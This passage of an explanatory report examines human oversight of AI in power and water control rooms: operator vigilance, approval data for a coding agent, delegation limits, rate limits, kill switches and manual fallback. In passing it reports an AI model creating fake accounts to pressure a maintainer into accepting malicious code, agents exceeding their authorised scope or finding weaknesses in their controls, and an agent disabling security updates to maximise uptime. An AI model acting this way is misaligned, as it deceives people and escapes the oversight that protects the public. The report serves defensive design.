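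These experiments probably overestimate how well people supervise a very reliable system. Researchers need enough errors to measure how often people catch them, so they usually make the AI wrong far more often than a utility would tolerate, and participants who have just seen a mistake have a reason to keep looking for more.

Direct evidence from control rooms is scarce. AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, has built simulators and defined 12 scenarios, 62 performance measures, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Its official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes these tools but gives no results on how well operators performed. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in four groups with different kinds of support, one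 of which included an AI adviser. But the participants' average age was 25, and groups of 23 are too small to reliably show anything but large differences. For now, a utility that wants to know how its own experienced staff supervise AI will have to measure it.

There is better evidence on how well people and AI perform together in general. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding AI tended to help where people were stronger, while adding people tended to hurt where the AI was stronger. AI has improved since those experiments, so it is presumably now stronger than people at more of the tasks. A utility might still accept a slightly worse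 average if the supervisor would actually catch the one recommendation that would black out a city, because average accuracy is not its main reason for keeping a supervisor.

### Seventy-three errors a year

As an illustration, suppose an AI in a control room makes 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. That is 73 errors in 73,000 recommendations a year. An operator who catches half of the errors lets about 36 through.

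The operator will also reject some good advice. If they wrongly reject just 1% of the correct recommendations, they will make about 729 mistaken rejections a year against about 36 justified ones, so only about one override in 21 will be right. The operator's colleagues, and in time the operator, will notice that overruling the AI is nearly always a mistake. That experience is enough to teach even a diligent operator to stop checking.

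A more reliable AI can make the service safer even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, the AI makes about seven errors a year, so even an operator who catches none lets through far fewer than 36. The risk comes from what the firm does next. It might give the AI ten times as many decisions because of its good record, which would bring the total back to 73 errors a year. An operator whose catch rate had meanwhile dropped to 10% would let about 66 of them through. The firm might also remove another protection because its safety documents are still based on the operator catching half the errors.

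The catch rate therefore needs to be measured, but it is hard to observe in normal work. A high approval rate does not reveal it, because a perfectly attentive operator would also approve 99.9% of these recommendations.

### Approving what an AI agent does

The largest recent body of data on approval comes from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer and has traditionally asked permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so neither figure by itself shows that users are careless.

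Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

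Auto mode, in which a second AI model rather than the user reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The AI reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few to support a precise rate, but they illustrate a general problem with using a person as a backstop. The errors a machine misses may also be hard for people to see, in which case a person adds less than their overall catch rate suggests.

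Anthropic was arguing for a product change when it published these results, and the testers were not working on their own code. Operators are trained, have a professional stake in the outcome, and usually know what a dangerous switching step looks like. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a control room. The decline over a session probably applies better there, because it agrees with decades of vigilance research. In the example above, an operator on an eight-hour shift would see about 67 recommendations, which is past the point where the testers did worst. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live computer systems behind a service. Its AI reviewer also let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

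Users pay more attention when an agent shows them a whole plan. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan gives reviewers something to think about, and they have fewer plans than requests to review. For a utility, this suggests asking an operator to approve a whole switching sequence, with its purpose and expected result, rather than twenty separate steps.

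Experienced users also supervise differently. An Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that they increasingly let the agent run without manual approval, though some may simply have been adjusting a cautious default to their preferences. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. In the terms used earlier, they move from being in the loop to being on it. This can be sensible for a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it is much less sensible for an operator whose AI might open the wrong breaker.

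So far this section has considered only an AI that makes mistakes, but an AI might also try to manipulate its supervisor. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model set up fake online accounts and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempt failed because people were vigilant. The paper lists critical infrastructure among the places where such persuasion would be most dangerous, but the scenarios it develops all concern AI laboratories, and the eight experts surveyed disagreed widely about which were riskiest. Nobody has yet measured how large the threat is to a grid operator.

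### Does a human supervisor make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. He argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies require, and that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt algorithms that should not be used at all. When an algorithm errs, the front-line worker who failed to stop it is blamed instead of the people who bought and designed it.

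His cases come from outside control rooms, and his argument is weaker where a physical process shows fairly soon that a decision was wrong. But the same pattern is easy to imagine in a utility. A vendor admits that its model makes occasional errors, the utility answers that an operator approves every step, and nobody asks how many errors the operator catches. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, calls human oversight crucial to introducing such tools. It also asks for rigorous testing and validation, which is better than relying on oversight alone, but a utility could easily quote only the part about oversight.

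An operator who catches 36 of 73 errors is still well worth having, provided nobody has weakened another protection because the operator is there. Green, who does not call for an end to human involvement, wants an institution to show that people can do the particular kind of oversight it proposes before it adopts an algorithm. He also wants the public to be able to review that evidence. For a utility, the dispute is then an empirical one about whether supervision can improve enough and whether the utility can prove that it has.

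### Can supervision improve?

The usual remedies are training, procedures and better design. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that these remedies can worsen the problem they are meant to solve, much as Bainbridge said of automation. A new procedure, for example, gives a busy operator one more thing to follow. The same warning may apply to the four more specific measures discussed next.

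Limits on alarm rates have the longest history. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in less than eleven minutes. Guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, now treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and one every five minutes as manageable. The 200 daily recommendations in the example would arrive about every seven minutes, on top of any ordinary alarms. Accident investigations show convincingly that too many alarms at once overwhelm operators. The thresholds come more from engineering experience than from controlled trials, and no one designed them for AI advice, which can take longer to check than an alarm takes to read.

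The utility could measure how often its staff catch errors by planting test faults. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. The practice addresses a well-established weakness, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In the example, planting one error a day would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 0.1% to about 0.6%. After a year, the utility would know its staff's overall catch rate to within about five percentage points.

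Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the system. A utility can reduce that danger by telling staff that tests occur, revealing each planted error as soon as the operator has responded, and preventing it from reaching the equipment. Making the errors realistic is harder, and if they are cruder than the model's own, the test will overstate how well operators catch real ones. There is good evidence that planted faults measure vigilance, but little that they raise it in control rooms.

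A third idea is to have operators form a judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar ways of forcing people to think reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice compared with showing explanations alone. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which makes those designs hard to keep in use. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered first, and some still switched to the wrong answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a gentler version, in which the AI gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. It did not significantly improve decisions, and people made little use of the evidence.

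Judging first also takes a lot of time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. If each independent judgment took five minutes, 200 recommendations a day would require almost 17 hours of work. A utility could do this for the few recommendations that might do serious harm, but hardly for all of them.

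Two findings indirectly support caps on workload. Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to competing tasks, and Anthropic's testers did worse as the number of requests grew, although testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. Neither finding shows where to set a cap. Mackworth's bored watchers showed that too little work is also a problem, so a sensible rule would set a minimum amount of active work as well as a maximum number of approvals.

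If a utility decided that one operator could properly review 20 recommendations in a shift, it would have to handle the other 47 another way. It could hire more operators, let the AI act alone where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, or stop using the AI for some of those decisions.

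## Which decisions should stay with people, and how are the limits enforced?

Some of the 47 recommendations that the operator can't review in a shift are far safer to leave to the AI than others. A limit on delegation is a rule or technical barrier that prevents the AI from making a particular decision or taking a particular action. To set one, a utility has to choose which decisions to withhold and then build a barrier that works even when the software behaves unexpectedly.

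A decision withheld from AI can often go to conventional automation instead of a person. For tasks that run in seconds, conventional automation is usually the safer choice.

### Criteria for withholding a decision

Severity is the harm from the worst plausible mistake, which can be much greater than the harm from an average one. If a pump-scheduling AI saves a little electricity every day but could drain the town's water tank, the utility should judge it by the harm an empty tank would do. Reversibility is whether someone can undo a mistake before it does harm. An operator can restore a pump's speed in seconds, but a utility may wait many months to replace a large transformer wrecked by a wrong switching step.

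The time available also matters, mostly because it determines what form human control can take. When a task takes only seconds, people have to choose the settings beforehand, and the remaining choice is whether an AI or a conventional device acts on them.

A person's approval is worth little unless that person can check the decision without asking the AI. An operator can see the effect of a pressure change on a gauge within a minute, but nobody can check a decision to leave a worn bearing in place until the bearing fails or is inspected.

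The last criterion is whether many sites would fail together. A model installed at ten sites can make the same mistake at all of them in the same hour, whereas ten human operators tend to make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that two pumping stations back each other up and each is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a fault in a shared model causes every failure and always stops both stations at once, the backup is useless and the town has neither station for about 88 hours a year, even though each is as reliable as before.

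Adding these criteria into a single score would be a mistake because they affect different decisions. Severity and reversibility determine how strict a limit should be, and the time available and the chance to check determine what kind of limit can work. The risk of common failure determines how many sites should run the same model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has outlined a similar framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that firms can automate the least risky actions first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Those are often tasks in which the software advises a person. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warns that more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. A utility's ratings can also be wrong, because they are forecasts about consequences.

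### Five tasks

The table applies the criteria to five tasks. The last column is a judgment, and a utility with different equipment could reasonably reach a different one.

| Task | Worst plausible mistake | Time available | Can people check the decision? | Could many sites fail together? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting voltage | Power plants disconnect in a cascade | Seconds to minutes | Yes, meters show the effect at once | Yes, if plants share a model | Conventional regulators act; AI may choose their targets within limits |
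| Scheduling maintenance | A worn part fails in service | Days to months | Only partly, because postponed work shows no result | Yes, if the model misjudges a common part | AI schedules; a person can overrule it |
| Restoring power after a blackout | Wrecked equipment, injured crews or a second collapse | Hours | Yes, by simulating each step first | Less likely, because crews work in stages | AI proposes; a person approves each stage |
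| Choosing whom to disconnect | Someone who depends on medical equipment loses power | Seconds to hours | No measurement can show that the choice was fair | Yes, if one ranking covers the region | People set the order; conventional automation may carry it out |
| Changing protection settings | Relays ignore a real fault or trip healthy lines | Days to weeks | Only by simulation until a fault occurs | Yes, because one template can cover hundreds of relays | Engineers decide; AI may draft and check |

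Fast voltage control doesn't require AI. Spain's operators could not connect their reactors by hand in time, but a conventional regulator can follow a voltage target within seconds, and engineers can read its rule. An AI might still help by choosing a better target every few minutes, within limits that the regulator enforces. Sharma and Pursiainen, whose four oversight modes the report set out at the start, would fully automate the task in their mapping closest to voltage control, instantaneous grid stabilisation, provided that system design and safeguards assure safety. Their name for this mode, "Fully AI-Automated", goes further than their argument about speed supports, because the need for speed rules out a person without showing that a learned model would do better than a relay.

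They put predictive maintenance under on-the-loop oversight, as the table does. The risk is easy to underrate because a wrongly postponed repair can go unnoticed until the part breaks, whereas a technician sent to make an unnecessary repair will find nothing wrong and report it. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional assessment of a maintenance AI meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists is replacing equipment too early. A utility should add the risk of missed failures, and should not let the AI delay any safety inspection beyond its fixed interval.

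Sharma and Pursiainen keep a person in the loop for restoration, and the criteria support them most clearly here. Engineers have hours to work and can simulate a step before taking it. Large blackouts are also rare, so a model has few real examples to learn from.

Their mapping doesn't mention choosing whom to disconnect. Suppose a grid is short of power and someone must decide which districts to cut off. A model could forecast the shortfall and list the customers on each line. It could not settle whether a factory's losses outweigh the discomfort of 3,000 households, because no fact about the grid can determine that. That decision should stay with people who can answer to the public for it, even if the model makes no mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen come close to this view when they keep people in command of crises that involve ethical trade-offs. The five criteria don't fully capture this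 reason for keeping people in charge, since four of them concern mistakes and their consequences.

Protection settings need the strictest limit of the five, even though engineers have more time for them than for most grid decisions. A wrong setting stays hidden until a fault occurs, and if the error came from a template, hundreds of relays may share it. An AI can usefully draft settings and look for inconsistencies, but it should not be able to write to a relay, and the engineer who approves a draft should check it with a separate calculation.

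Sharma and Pursiainen base the choice of mode on the complexity and risk of a task, the consequences of error, response time, the operator's mental load, legal and ethical requirements, and what people and machines each do well. They discuss cascading failures at length but don't make shared failure a criterion, and they don't ask whether anyone can check the result. These omissions matter most for protection settings, where an AI could meet all the listed criteria and still put the same hidden error into relays across a whole region.

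### Limiting what an AI can reach

The criteria so far apply to tasks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) instead proposes restricting an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. It focuses on these because researchers don't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on how much of each would be dangerous. For example, a utility can list the equipment a model is connected to even though it can't measure the model's capacity for deception.

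The deployment context is the setting in which an AI is used and what it is used for. Stix and colleagues contrast an AI that transcribes old documents for the military with one that helps select targets. They call a context high-stakes when a malfunction could cause severe harm and is likely to spread because of features such as complexity and limited time. Their examples include critical infrastructure. Their review supports this only with two hypothetical scenarios, but a power grid fits their definition without them. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

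Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which an AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. Permissions are what it is authorised to do with them. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an AI may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but not be permitted to publish any. At a waterworks, a network link to the pump controller is an affordance and the right to change the pump's speed is a permission. Stix and colleagues would allow an AI only what its task strictly needs, and would review what is allowed at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They also warn that an advanced AI might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more.

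Where it has the choice, a utility should remove an AI system's means of taking a prohibited action, such as a cable to the equipment, as well as its permission to take it. An administrator can change a software permission by mistake, but is much less likely to install a missing cable by mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nearly the same three factors and gives energy grids as an example of a critical environment. The approach is therefore gaining acceptance, though mainly as a sensible precaution. Stix and colleagues give no measurements of how much each restriction reduces risk.

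### What the security agencies recommend

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's Signals Directorate and their partners published the most detailed official guidance for utilities. Its central advice is to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

When an AI does update control logic, the agencies recommend intervention points, which are conditions under which a person must step in. They suggest basing these on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes of state. For example, an AI that sets pump speeds might work alone in ordinary conditions but have to wait for an operator if pressure crosses a threshold, two gauges disagree or the plant switches to storm operation. This reserves the operator's attention for the few occasions that matter, which is consistent with the research on vigilance.

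Utilities should also define thresholds for reverting to conventional automation or manual operation, for instance when the quality of the AI's output falls below a set level. Safety and incident procedures should cover the ways the AI can fail and explain how to bypass or replace it. This may be overlooked when a team installs an AI as an efficiency project and never talks to the people who maintain the emergency procedures.

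The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting connection back in. Where data has to cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise investigators may find a valve closure by the AI logged under a shift supervisor's name.

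The agencies also want buyers to negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features under specified conditions, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

All of this is voluntary, since the document states that it neither imposes requirements nor overrides existing ones. It also contains almost no numbers. A utility could follow it fully and still set its thresholds so loosely that they never trigger, or write a bypass procedure and never test it.

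Anomaly detection is better as an addition to fixed safety limits than as a replacement for them. The agencies say that a utility's software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as its processes mature. A fixed limit may be crude, but an engineer can read it and know what it will do. Many anomaly detectors are themselves learned models, so replacing the fixed limit with one would bring back the uncertainty that the limit was there to contain.

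Advice on AI agents is stricter. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, and partners in four other countries published guidance that would restrict agents to low-risk tasks. The guidance mainly concerns office IT, but its intended readers include infrastructure firms. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Giving an agent general authority over a control room would clearly go against this advice.

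### Barriers outside the model

A developer can train a model to respect limits or write the limits into its instructions, but a utility also has to enforce them outside the model. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on real systems, which the NCSC called a serious reminder of the risks. Its interim advice that August, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, was that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards inside a model or agent framework. The NCSC also warned that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so an outside barrier is stronger if the AI has no way to reach it.

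The simplest barrier is read-only access. A one-way device sends readings from the plant to the AI and has no physical path for a signal to return. The AI's advice appears on a separate screen, and an operator who agrees with it enters the command by hand. This prevents the software from moving equipment, though a bad recommendation can still mislead the operator. A utility that wants the AI to control equipment directly has to open a return channel, which should accept only a short list of commands, such as a new speed for pump 3.

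A separate safety system protects the equipment when other controls fail. In a water tank, this might be a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water reaches a high level, regardless of any computer's commands. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. The safety system has to be independent of the AI, because if both read the same level gauge, one stuck gauge disables both.

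An approval gate is software that holds a command until a named person releases it. For the gate to work, each approval must apply to one exact command, so that any later change to the command cancels the approval. The approval must also lapse when conditions change, because a pump start that was safe when an operator approved it at 14:00 may be unsafe at 15:00 if a pipe has burst. If nobody responds, the gate should keep holding the command.

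### How a rate limit gives operators time

A rate limit restricts how fast the AI may change something. Suppose an AI controls chlorine dosing at a waterworks (the figures here are illustrative). The water normally leaves with 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/l), a conventional controller enforces a ceiling of 2.0, and the AI may change the level by at most 0.1 in any ten minutes. If the AI develops a fault and raises the dose as fast as it can:

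time to reach the ceiling = (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ 0.1 × 10 minutes = 100 minutes

That is how long the operator has to notice. Without the rate limit, the AI could order the maximum dose at once, and the operator would have only as long as the pump takes to respond. The limit therefore makes it possible for a person to supervise the task, and the utility can set it to suit the operator. If staff need two hours, the limit has to be about 0.08 mg/l per ten minutes.

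A utility should make the same calculation for a falling dose, since too little chlorine lets microbes survive. If the floor is 0.5 mg/l, a fault that lowers the dose would bring chlorine down to it in 50 minutes, so the operator has 50 minutes rather than 100.

An operator can also run out of time if many sites fail at once. Suppose an alarm sounds when the level passes 1.2 mg/l, 20 minutes into a rising fault and 80 minutes before the level reaches the ceiling. An operator who needs 15 minutes to check a site and switch it to conventional dosing can deal with five sites in that time. If the firm runs the same model at 12 sites and all of them fail together, the other seven will reach the ceiling. The firm could add staff, let the alarm switch each site over automatically, or stagger model updates across the sites.

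A rate limit also can't detect a false reading. If the chlorine sensor reads too low, the AI may raise the dose steadily while the screen shows a normal level, and the ceiling won't help if the controller uses the same sensor. A second sensor or a daily hand-tested sample can reveal the error. These limits don't prevent a small error from lasting either. An AI could hold the water at 1.9 mg/l for a month without breaking any of them, so the utility might add a limit on the weekly average.

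### Permissions that expire

Software often checks what a user may do only once, when a program starts. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an attacker can exploit a permission long after the reason for it has gone. They describe a customer support agent with broad access from the start. When an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using old authorisations to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time.

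The remedy is to check every command when the AI issues it and to make permissions expire. Tsipursky's opinion column *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests giving an agent on a telecoms network a credential that lasts only for a maintenance window. Any task the agent passes to another program should inherit the same limits. With an expiry time, a permission ends even if people forget to withdraw it after the work is finished.

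The hazard is that a permission may expire halfway through a job. An agent that has shut off one water main but not yet opened its replacement should keep its access, or an operator should be ready to finish the work.

### A stop command that reaches everything

Stopping an AI may not stop the actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The same is true of a command already in a valve controller's queue.

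*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists other ways a stop can fail. Some programs have to take part in their own shutdown, so one that has stopped responding can delay it indefinitely. The program may have moved to a different machine, or the order may have to pass through another controller that is slow or doesn't comply. Stopping can also do damage if it interrupts a job after its destructive steps but before its constructive ones. If a stop works but proves to be a false alarm, people may hesitate to issue the next one.

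OpenAI has built a system that can stop an AI job without relying on the job's own code to cooperate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes Control Room, which the company uses for its research. Each job has an identity number. The computers that run a model check this number with a central service before producing any output for the job, and they produce none if someone has stopped it. OpenAI reports that stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

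The company reported this figure for its own research jobs, but the design would suit a utility. In 35 seconds, the faulty dosing AI could change the chlorine level by less than 0.01 mg/l. The same delay would make the stop useless on the grid in the earlier example, where frequency reached 49 Hz in about three seconds. Control Room blocks further output from the model, but a utility would also need a way to cancel commands that had already reached its equipment.

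A drill can show whether a stop command reaches everything an AI agent has started. Tsipursky proposes having a test agent begin several harmless simulated changes, including a queued update and a pending message to a contractor, then withdrawing its permission halfway through. Staff would then check by independent means that the queued actions stopped, that the credentials no longer work and that the logs recorded what happened. He makes a similar case for water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the drill should include agents working as a team, and that no agent should get access to systems until it has passed. These proposals come from opinion pieces that report no results, but discovering a fault in a drill does less harm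 than discovering it in an emergency.

### A simple controller behind the AI

Run-time assurance protects the state of the whole plant, whereas the barriers described so far each restrict a single command or quantity. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The design has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that performs less well but engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. The complex controller can be an AI.

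Engineers first define the safe states, such as those with chlorine between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/l. Then they work out which of these are recoverable, meaning that the plain controller can keep the plant safe from there as long as disturbances stay within an assumed range. The monitor uses the recoverable states as the operating envelope. Each time the AI issues a command, the monitor predicts the worst state the command could produce before the next check. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. If it isn't, the monitor blocks the command and hands over to the plain controller.

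The plant starts in a recoverable state, and every command the monitor allows leaves it in one, so the plain controller can always take over in time. This holds even if the AI issues commands at random. The engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor and the plain controller, which may be a few hundred lines of code, and don't need to explain how the model works.

In the dosing example, suppose the plain controller needs 20 minutes to halt a rise, because treated water is already on its way through the works. The level could climb by another 0.01 mg/l per minute during that time. The monitor therefore has to act before the ceiling:

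handover point = 2.0 − (0.01 × 20) = 1.8 mg/l

A faulty AI would raise the level to 1.8 in 80 minutes. The plain controller would then take over and keep the level at or below 2.0, even if the operator were asleep. If the plain controller needed 60 minutes, the handover point would fall to 1.4, leaving the AI a much narrower range to work in. Performance therefore suffers directly when the fallback is slow or when the AI can change the level quickly.

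A person should decide when the AI gets control back. If the monitor returned control automatically, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes and wear out the equipment. The utility should also count the handovers, because an increase from one a month to one a day suggests, before anything goes wrong, that the model no longer fits the plant.

This is the strongest of the barriers, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The monitor can't protect against a false sensor reading or a disturbance larger than the engineers allowed for. The plain controller also has to work when it is needed, which depends on maintenance and on staff who know how to run the plant with it.

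### Do engineers know which states are safe?

Critics of this approach can argue that the hardest part is knowing which states are safe. Engineers need that knowledge to draw an envelope, but the worst failures tend to come from states that nobody had thought about. Critics can draw on Sharma and Pursiainen, who hold that surprise is a permanent feature of complex infrastructure, that people can't imagine some risks beforehand, and that the causes of some crises become clear only afterwards. The Iberian blackout fits this description. A minute before the cascade, the voltage was within its permitted range, so a monitor that checked only that range would have detected no problem.

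Part of the answer is that an envelope needs only enough states that engineers are sure are safe, not every safe state. Leaving out a safe state reduces performance somewhat but adds no danger. Operators and conventional controllers also rely on incomplete knowledge. Wrong limits for a waterworks would be wrong for a human operator too, so the objection counts against AI only if AI makes gaps in that knowledge more dangerous.

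An AI told to minimise cost will often run a plant at the edge of its permitted limits, because those limits are what prevent further savings. The plant then spends more time in operating states that experienced staff used to avoid and that engineers know least about. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts, following the instruction but defeating its purpose. A utility can reduce this risk by first restricting the AI to states the plant has often been in, then widening the limits only after testing each extension.

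Deciding what to do outside the envelope is harder. Some factories can be shut down safely, but a water supply or a grid can't be switched off without harm. If an unusual storm pushed fifty sites out of their envelopes within a minute, the fifty simultaneous handovers could themselves cause a disturbance. Engineers can stagger the handovers and simulate them beforehand, but they can't promise that the plain controller will respond correctly in conditions nobody foresaw. A person with authority therefore has to be available when the monitor has no good option left. Run-time assurance mainly protects against a faulty AI, which is a large benefit, but it doesn't protect against every kind of surprise.

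### What do tight limits cost?

A second objection is that limits tight enough to be safe remove the reason for buying the AI. In the dosing example, a storm may wash dirt into the river, and the water may suddenly need 0.5 mg/l more chlorine. The AI can raise the dose by only 0.1 mg/l every ten minutes, so it would take 50 minutes to get there even if it detected the change immediately, and under-treated water could leave the works in the meantime. Doubling the rate limit would cut that to 25 minutes, but a faulty AI would then reach the ceiling in 50 minutes instead of 100, and the floor in 25 instead of 50.

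Instead of accepting a fixed compromise, the operator could approve a faster rate for the four hours of the storm, with a permission that expires automatically. Where one direction is clearly safer, the limit can be looser in that direction, so that an AI may lower the pressure in a weak pipe quickly but raise it only slowly. A faster fallback would also help, because the handover point could then be closer to the ceiling.

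For many present uses, the limits also sacrifice less than the objection suggests. Most known uses of AI at power utilities are forecasting demand, sorting alarms or predicting breakdowns, which AI can do almost as well with read-only access. The objection is stronger for active AI, where the benefit comes from acting quickly and often. If such systems become much better than conventional controllers, each limit will mean giving up a noticeable benefit.

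Stix and colleagues concede that their restrictions reduce what an AI can do and so may make it less useful, and they expect that over time "expected economic gain will dictate" wider permissions and more sensitive uses. They also argue that highly advanced AI with such access would sooner or later cause a loss of control, because nobody could prove that it would never malfunction. They present this argument as speculation, and it is weaker than the rest. A small chance of failure each year is a reason for precaution, but the failure could come in five years or five hundred. Their expectation about permissions doesn't depend on such an assumption about future AI, because a utility can already loosen a limit by editing one number.

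A utility can at least make the trade-off visible. Anyone who proposes raising the dosing limit from 0.1 to 0.2 should have to state in writing that the change cuts the operator's time from 50 minutes to 25, counting the faster route to the floor, and someone outside the project should have to sign that statement.

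## Can the service run with the AI switched off?

A stop command, an expired permission or a run-time monitor can switch off the AI while the town still needs water. If nothing else can run the pumps, the water supply stops too. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece, distinguishes human override, the power to stop the AI, from operational fallback, the ability to carry on afterwards. A utility can lose its fallback while keeping the override if operators stop practising, other sources of information disappear and procedures assume that the AI is always there.

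Without a fallback, operators will also be slower to use the stop button. Suppose an operator suspects that a pumping AI is faulty, and that a real fault would do $10 million of damage unless someone stops the AI (the figures here are illustrative). Stopping it is worthwhile if:

probability that the AI is faulty > cost of stopping ÷ damage that stopping prevents

With a good fallback, switching off the AI might cost $20,000 in overtime and wasted energy, so the operator should do it once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2%. If switching it off leaves the town without water for a day, at a cost of $2 million, the operator should wait until the probability reaches 20%. Early signs of a fault are usually ambiguous, so an operator without a good fallback will often still be waiting when the damage starts.

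The right to switch off an AI can be worth having even if using it stops the service. In February 2020, ransomware encrypted the screens that operators at a US gas pipeline company relied on. The attack didn't reach the controllers, but the company shut the pipeline for about two days because operators could no longer monitor it, as Hammer recounts in a newsletter on attacks against US utilities. The company could tolerate that interruption, but a hospital can't go two days without water, so the right to switch off is worth least where an interruption itself causes serious harm.

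### Utilities that went back to manual work

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a case study from an Idaho National Laboratory programme on operational technology security. An analyst quoted by Insurance Journal (2016) said the attackers had "blinded" the operators in every way possible. The companies recovered quickly by disconnecting the infected computers and switching to manual operation, with crews closing breakers at the substations.

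*NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, notes that operations remained constrained for a substantial period after the attack. Crews can restore power by hand in an evening, but running a network by hand for weeks takes many more people and leaves the control room with much less information.

Operators in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, faced an easier test in November 2023, when attackers got into a controller at a booster station that pumps water to two townships. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. According to Hammer, the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand.

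No AI was involved in either recovery. The three Ukrainian companies and the Aliquippa utility had lost conventional control equipment, and their staff probably still did some manual work in a normal month. The cases show that manual fallback can work when trained people have hours to reach equipment that still has hand controls. A utility that has relied on AI for ten years may lack the trained people, the hand controls and the time.

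### Air France 447

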